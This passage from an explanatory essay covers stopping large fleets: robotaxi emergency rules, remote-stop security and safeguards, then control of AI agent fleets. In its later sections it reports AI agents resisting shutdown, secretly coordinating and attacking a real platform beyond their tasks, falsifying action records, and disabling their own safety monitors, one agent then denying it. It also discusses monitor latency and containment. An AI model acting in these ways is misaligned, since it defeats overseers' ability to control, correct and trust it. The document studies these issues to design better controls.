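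San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan is instead seeking a fee to recover the city's costs when a robotaxi impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. In July, her office hoped the fee would take effect before the end of the year. It would leave companies free to decide how to avoid these incidents, but it would not help a patient whose ambulance is delayed.

Congress may settle part of the argument. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would set national standards for keeping autonomous vehicles out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). California's vehicle code gives way to federal regulations where the two conflict, so a weak national standard could replace a stricter state one.

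National rules and local authority are compatible if they cover different things. A national standard could set the format of an emergency message and how companies verify the sender, while a local fire chief decides when and where to use it. Today, a dispatcher in a city with four robotaxi companies may have to send the same message four times.

### Should large fleets need extra permits?

Koopman and Missy Cummings, the former adviser to NHTSA, have called for additional permits for large fleets. In California, for example, a company needs new approval to drive in a new area, use a new type of road or a new vehicle model, change its hours, or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, but not to add cars. It could go from 800 cars in a city to 8,000 on the same permit, although its safety case, the structured argument that its cars are safe enough, may mention the expected fleet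 size.

Permit tests also assess the individual car more than the fleet. A robotaxi company has to complete 50,000 test miles before it can deploy commercially, a distance Waymo's 3,000 cars drove about every two hours in early 2026. This requirement doesn't test whether 800 cars would overwhelm the remote staff in a blackout.

The case against such permits is that any threshold is arbitrary. Five hundred cars in a small town could cause more trouble than 3,000 across 13 regions, and a company could keep its fleet just below the limit. A slow permit process would also delay safer cars, and the DMV can already reduce the size of a fleet after something goes wrong.

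But cutting a fleet afterwards does little to protect against a rare event, because the first warning may be the disaster itself. A better permit would depend on a test, not just a number. Before doubling its cars in a city, a company could simulate a blackout with the planned fleet and show that it can still answer emergency calls within 30 seconds and clear most cars from the road. The test would cause little delay for a company that was ready.

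### A stop channel is also a target

The better a fleet's stop command works, the more damage a false one can do. A false command that halted 1,600 robotaxis in their lanes would repeat the stoppage seen during the San Francisco blackout on a larger scale, with no power failure needed. The command could come from an outside attacker, a dismissed employee, a supplier under pressure from its government, or an official who wants to stop one particular passenger.

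In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, tested two electric buses, one from the Chinese maker Yutong and one from the Dutch company VDL. It ran the tests inside a mountain, where outside signals could not interfere. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and run diagnostics, and that this access extended to the battery and power system. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus did not have remote updates.

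Ruter did not find that Yutong had ever misused this access, and the link did not allow anybody to steer the bus. Yutong said it followed local law and used the data for maintenance. The test showed that Yutong could misuse the access, not that it intended to. Almost any vehicle that gets its software over the air carries the same risk, wherever it is made, including the robotaxis whose faults Waymo repairs remotely. Removing the bus's SIM card would cut the connection, but the operator would also lose the updates that fix security holes.

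In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. Some of the machines travelled over 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves found that they had been locked remotely, CNN reported. Few people outside Russia would object to this use of a remote stop, but the lock works the same way whoever sends the command. A country whose harvest depended on such machines would have reason to ask who could send it.

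Researchers have also found security flaws in commercial robots. In 2022 the security company Cynerio disclosed five flaws in the system that controls a widely used hospital delivery robot. The flaws could have let an outsider take control of the machines, and the manufacturer issued fixes. In 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of several walking robots from the Chinese company Unitree. Many robots shared the same built-in secret, so an attacker who extracted it from one could deliberately cause a common-cause failure by using it on others nearby. A compromised robot could in principle also attack the next.

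California requires companies to certify that their vehicles meet applicable industry standards for resisting intrusions and "false vehicle control commands", but it doesn't name a standard. Its emergency rules also create a new vulnerability, because an official can send an order by any common means of communication and the company has two minutes to act. Someone who convincingly imitated a dispatcher might clear a district of robotaxis. The rules give companies 30 business days to set this up with each official who wants to use it, which is a good time to agree on how callers will prove their identity.

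### Four safeguards and the time they take

Operators can protect the stop channel with authentication, a second approver, limits on each account and a log. The delays below are rough estimates for a well-run control room.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Delay in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Signed commands | Forged orders and recordings of old ones | Well under a second |
| Sign-in with a physical key | Stolen passwords | 5 to 30 seconds, or none if staff sign in when their shift starts |
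| Second approver | One dishonest, deceived or mistaken person | 30 seconds to several minutes |
| Limited scope | One account that can stop everything | None within the limits, minutes beyond them |
| Log | Misuse that nobody would otherwise discover | None |

**Authentication** checks that an order comes from someone entitled to give it. With a digital signature, the control centre signs each command with a secret key, and every machine carries a matching public key that can check signatures but can't create them. An attacker who takes one machine apart therefore can't use what they find to command the rest, as they could with the walking robots' shared secret. Each command also needs a sequence number or timestamp so that machines can reject old orders that someone has recorded and resent.

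A telephone call from a fire dispatcher has no signature. The company could call back on a known number, but if that takes 45 seconds, only 75 seconds of the two minutes remain. For a small area, it makes sense to obey first and check afterwards, because a false order would cause only some detours. If the order covers half the city, the company should call back before obeying.

**Two-person approval** suits orders that would do great damage if they were false. Waymo's fleet drove about 400 miles a minute in early 2026. Even if a fault caused a serious crash every 10,000 miles, a terrible rate, waiting a minute for a second approver would add 0.04 crashes on average, while a false halt could leave cars standing in traffic lanes all over the country. At a mine, by contrast, a truck may be seconds away from a worker, so nobody there should need a colleague's permission to use the all-stop.

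The approvers also have to be available. If two particular people must agree, and each can be reached within a minute 95% of the time, the order is late about one time in ten. If any two of five people can approve it, the order is late about one time in 33,000. These figures assume that people are unavailable for unrelated reasons. A network failure could cut off all five at once, so the operator needs a second way to reach them.

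**Limited scope** means each account can give only certain orders, in certain places, for a certain time. A San Francisco dispatcher could close streets in San Francisco for a few hours but could not halt cars in Phoenix. The operator can also cap the number of machines one person can stop, for example at 50, and require a second approver above that. These limits can delay the response when a wildfire crosses a county line, because the dispatcher has to find somebody with authority on the other side.

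Logging makes misuse harder to hide, though it cannot prevent it. The log should record who gave each order, why, and which machines obeyed, and it should be stored where the person giving the orders can't change it. The log matters most for orders against a single car. A police officer who has a robotaxi immobilised may also be detaining its passenger, and without a record neither the passenger nor a court can easily find out why.

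Authorization checks should apply to remote stop commands, which can reach thousands of machines, but they should not slow down the stop button on the machine itself. An emergency stop has to respond to a single human action, so a worker beside a robot must not need a password to use it. That leaves the button open to pranks, but a prankster has to be there in person and can usually stop only one machine.

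An attacker may also be able to stop a fleet without forging an order. If the fleet runs on permissions that expire, jamming the renewals will stop it, and no signature can prevent that. Designing robotaxis to park when they lose contact, instead of stopping in their lanes, therefore improves security as well as safety.

Where a stationary machine is harmless, restarting a fleet should require stricter checks than stopping it. In a mine or a warehouse, one person could be allowed to stop the fleet, while two would have to agree to restart it. An intruder there could do more harm by cancelling a stop while a technician was among the machines than by ordering one.

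## Which of these lessons apply to fleets of AI agents and general-purpose robots?

Most of the lessons about stopping also apply to general-purpose robots, because they have motors, brakes and a position on a map. The lessons are harder to apply to software agents. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps by running programs, sending messages and using accounts, and one company may run thousands of them. Some fleet methods work better on agents than on trucks, but others depend on properties that trucks have and software lacks.

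### General-purpose robots at work

A haul truck does one job, so its designers can decide in advance how it should stop safely. A general-purpose robot may stack boxes in the morning and wipe tables in the afternoon, using a large learned model that turns camera images and an instruction into movement.

The first commercial humanoids worked in places much like a robot-only warehouse floor. In 2024 the logistics company GXO began using Agility Robotics' two-legged Digit near Atlanta to move plastic bins in an area separate from people. In 2025 humanoids made by Figure loaded metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, and Figure counted how often a person had to step in during a shift.

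Home robots need a different kind of supervision. When 1X began taking orders for its Neo home robot in October 2025, it planned to have its own staff steer the robot, with the owner's permission, through chores it had not learned. This is remote driving, which takes far more staff than answering a robot's questions. If each robot needed five minutes of remote driving in every hour, the fan-out formula would give 55/5 + 1, or 12 robots per person. A hundred thousand robots working on the same evening would then need over 8,000 people. The only field crew available would be the owner, who lacks the training of a mine worker or a warehouse technician.

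What the robot is holding also affects how it should stop. If its grip releases when the power is cut, it drops the object, but if its grip stays closed, it may trap somebody's hand. A designer can solve this for a robot that lifts only bins of a known weight, but not for one that handles everything in a kitchen.

### Why the model should not control the stop

Telling a general-purpose robot to stop has the same weakness as giving Amazon's Proteus an emergency command in plain language, because software has to interpret the words first. In a general-purpose robot, the model that interprets them may be the part that has already failed. Researchers have also found that some AI models sometimes interfere with their own shutdown, even when instructed to allow it. This may be rare in ordinary use, but an emergency stop has to work in rare cases too.

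The stop button should therefore act on a layer below the model. In a typical walking robot, the model chooses what to do, a much faster balance controller keeps the robot upright, and the motors move it. A category 1 stop can disconnect the model at once and keep only the balance controller running until the robot has crouched. Agility announced a category 1 stop and a separate safety controller for its Digit robot in 2025. In some newer designs, the balance controller is a learned network, which engineers can't check as thoroughly as a relay.

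The model can still help. The safety controller could give it two seconds to make the robot put down what it is holding, then stop the robot regardless of what the model has done. The stop then doesn't depend on the model, provided the model cannot change the time limit.

### Keeping a list of agents

Counting acknowledgements requires a correct list of machines. A mine's list of trucks changes only when somebody buys or retires one, but a fleet of agents can grow during the count, because an agent with the right permissions can start others. If one agent starts two helpers, and each new helper starts two more, there are 2,047 agents after ten rounds.

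A list that someone updates by hand can't keep up with that. It is safer to make registration a condition of access, so that an unregistered copy may run but can't open a file or spend money. Microsoft sells a product of this kind, Agent 365, which it describes as a "unified control plane" for a company's agents, whatever tools or models they were built with. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, compares the list to a bank's register of who may sign for what. An analyst doesn't get signing rights over the treasury account just for being brilliant. Neely argues that most companies have no such register for their agents.

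An internal register is of little use to outsiders. If a stranger's agent floods a booking site with orders, the site's staff need to know whom to call. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes identifiers that link an agent to its user or to other responsible parties, as a number plate links a car to its owner. People with something to hide will leave the identifier off, so the system works only where websites and banks turn away agents that lack one.

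### Stopping in the middle of a task

The stop categories for machinery have rough equivalents in software.

| Category | Machine | Software agent | Main danger for the agent's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power at once | End the program and cancel its access | Half-done work |
| 1 | Brake, then cut power | Finish or undo the current step, then cancel access | The current step may be the harmful one |
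| 2 | Brake, keep power on | Wait, with access still valid | A message or timer may set it going again |

Halting an AI agent can leave work half done, which can cause trouble just as a car stopped in a junction can. If someone halts an agent after it has moved 6,000 of 10,000 customer accounts to a new system, customers may be in both systems, in neither, or have a payment recorded in only one. A single database can avoid this by making a group of changes either completely or not at all.

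When a task spans several companies, they have no shared way to undo it. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed breaking long jobs into steps and pairing each step with another that compensates for it, such as a refund for a payment. Chan and colleagues similarly call for ways to roll back what agents do, but neither method can reverse some actions, such as sending an email.

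Milder commands are therefore even more valuable than they are on the road. An operator who suspects a fault in how agents handle payments can block their access to payments and leave everything else running, just as Waymo suspended freeway driving but kept the rest of its service going. This is quick and leaves fewer tasks unfinished than halting every agent.

The comparison with vehicles fails on speed, because a fleet of AI agents can take thousands of actions before a supervisor responds. If 1,000 agents each act every five seconds, they take 12,000 actions a minute. A supervisor who needs two minutes to understand an alert and order a pause lets 24,000 more actions through. Automatic monitoring can also be too slow. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that OpenAI's AI monitor has reviewed tens of millions of records of its coding agents' work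 and flags misbehaviour within 30 minutes. It caught every incident that staff had reported and some that they had missed. But an agent acting every five seconds would take 360 actions in half an hour. Monitoring at that speed can help the operator find a pattern of misbehaviour and stop it from recurring. To prevent the first occurrence, the operator needs limits that apply before an agent acts, such as a cap on how much it can spend or delete in an hour.

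### Permissions, approvals and locks

Renewable permission is the lesson that transfers best to AI agents. Unlike a vehicle, an agent needs no distance to stop when its access expires, and it usually doesn't block anyone's way. If access lasted five minutes, each agent in the example could take at most 60 more actions after the operator stopped renewing it. But letting access expire may not stop what an agent has set up elsewhere. A scheduled job may keep running after the agent that created it has stopped, and a password that the agent copied into a file works until somebody changes it.

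Requests for human approval form the same kind of queue as requests from robotaxis, but agents can fill it in seconds. The queue therefore needs a cap. For example, ten people who take two minutes over each decision can make five a minute, so if no request should wait more than ten minutes, the queue should hold no more than 50. When the queue is full, the system should stop agents from starting work that will need approval. This option suits agents better than robotaxis, because a waiting robotaxi can hold up an ambulance.

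The people are the weaker part, because each of those ten would make 240 decisions in an eight-hour shift, and approving requests soon becomes a habit if nearly all of them are harmless. Grouping identical requests reduces the number of decisions, but one careless approval then applies to hundreds of agents, whereas the remote assistant who misjudged the school bus in Austin affected one car.

The difference between waiting and locked machines matters at least as much in software. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents in which an idle agent wakes when a new task or message arrives. Such an agent is only waiting, like the two mine trucks that drove off during recovery. To lock it, the operator has to hold back its messages and cancel its access until a person releases it. The lock also has to cover the task and the accounts, because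 another copy of the agent could pick up the same task. An agent released after a night's pause should check its plan again, since the price it was about to pay, for example, may have changed.

### Restarting in stages

Operators can release a new version to a few agents first, as they do with vehicles, but a small release is just as likely to miss rare faults. Software is much easier to test because an operator can replay thousands of recorded tasks on a new version in an afternoon without putting customers or road users at risk, whereas a fix for how vehicles handle floods has to be tested in real floods.

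Recovery can still bring the fault back. Many agents keep notes to help them resume long jobs, and if the notes contain the bad plan, a corrected agent may read them and carry on with it. Staff have to inspect or discard the notes as well as replace the software. A small trial can also miss anything that happens only when many agents interact.

### When agents find one another

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended each to work alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some recognised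 that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

Mine trucks can collide or stop together because they share a network, but a faulty truck does not spread its fault to others. Agents can fail independently or from a common cause, and one agent's failure can also cause another's. The usual formulas leave out this third kind of failure.

A simple model gives an idea of the effect. Suppose one agent in a fleet would misbehave by itself, and each agent that misbehaves draws in R others on average. While R is below 1, the expected total is:

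1 / (1 − R)

If each misbehaving agent causes an average of R others to misbehave, one initial case leads to an average total of two misbehaving agents when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. When R is 1 or more, only the size of the fleet and the means of contact limit the spread. Testing agents one at a time measures how often the first one misbehaves, but it does not measure R. An operator can lower R by cutting off contact between agents, without making any single agent more reliable.

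Coordination also makes partial stops less reliable. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the message board handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources as its computing budget ran down, and the successor then assigned jobs across the group. Stopping the first agent at that point would have achieved very little. To stop such a group, an operator has to identify its members by tracing which agents have communicated with each other, because they may run different software versions and work on different tasks. The operator also has to cut off the agents' access to the group's messages and stored files.

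The activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. This is consistent with the case for permissions that expire by default, but it does not prove that time limits work, because METR does not know why so many runs ended together.

An agent's own report is also poor evidence that it has stopped. METR found that agents had researched how to alter the records of their actions, and that about 7% of the records it evaluated contained some small-scale falsification. A robotaxi can wrongly confirm that it has stopped because a sensor is broken, but it doesn't send false replies to further a plan. Operators should confirm that an agent has stopped by checking the systems around it, which can show that its account has no new activity.

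AI agents also have no physical area to fence. A truck can leave a geofence only by crossing a drawn line, but the boundary around an agent consists of every connection it can use, and one forgotten connection leaves it open. AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Fencing agents is still worthwhile, but the operator should plan for a breach, as mine operators plan for a truck that ignores its stop command.

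### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases of AI agents disabling safety monitoring during its internal coding work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent that had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later another agent removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

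OpenAI did not class these incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The company has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The first case looks more like over-literal obedience than evasion, since alerts are a kind of message. The false denial in the second case is harder to explain as obedience.

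The answer matters for predicting what agents will do next, but much less for designing the controls. In both cases the agents could reach the equipment monitoring them. A mine truck's driving software can't rewire its emergency stop, and an agent should likewise be unable to alter its monitor. A heartbeat, a regular signal from the monitor to the system that grants access, would help here too. If the signal stopped, the agent would lose its access within seconds, whatever its reason for interfering with the monitor.

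An earlier edition of METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* noted that no agent on the list had taken effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The October disclosures make it less safe to assume that routine monitoring is enough.

OpenAI also suspended access to a model after an agent repeatedly got around its restrictions, then brought it back with stronger safeguards, including monitoring of whole sequences of actions, according to *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions*. Monitoring the sequence helps because each step can seem harmless by itself.

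### Who is responsible in a team of agents?

Agents can also fail as a group by doing too little. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two requirements.

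Teams of agents mostly made worse choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, a team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's. For two weaker models, the gaps were only about 1 and 5 points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's record alone, or from the team's record on another task.

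The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix the harm when they found it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This evidence isn't conclusive, because they did not control which runs included a fix, and on the news task the same behaviours explained the gap much less well.

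Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to name one agent safety lead, with authority to change any part of the work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

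Srinivasan and colleagues studied agents that kept too strictly to their assigned tasks, while in the July attack OpenAI's agents went far beyond theirs. Urging every agent to show more initiative might fix the first problem but worsen the second. Giving one agent a defined duty to check the team's work as a whole is safer, though it may share the other agents' mistakes if it runs on the same model. A person should still hold the power to stop the team.

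### What companies have proposed

Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct on 14 September 2026 and expects it to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft covers only the company's in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

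That is a sensible aim for training, but accepting shutdown still depends on the model's cooperation, so the requirement helps least when training has failed. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) recognises this possibility. The risks it tracks include a model that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down.

A month after the draft code came out, the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a different place for the control. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argues that companies should treat models like powerful employees who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He writes that the controls on what a model can do "must sit outside the model", that an authorised person should always be able to pause it or shut it down mid-task, and that no model should be the only check on its own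 work. The reasoning is similar to that behind a separate emergency stop. His proposal is stronger than the draft code's because it does not assume that the model will behave as intended.

Others want the same power written into general rules. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, calls in its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* for powerful AI systems to have an off-switch that people can use promptly. METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Mines in Western Australia already have to report a machine that fails to stop on command, and much of what is known about driverless trucks comes from such reports.

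These proposals leave out the details that matter most in a large fleet. Nadella writes about stopping a model but doesn't address stopping 10,000 agents that share one, or say who should finish or undo the work they leave behind. ISO's mining standard calls for suppliers to state the longest delay before a truck's brakes come on. A company that sells agents could similarly publish the longest time between an order to stop and the last action by any agent, measured in a drill with the whole fleet running.
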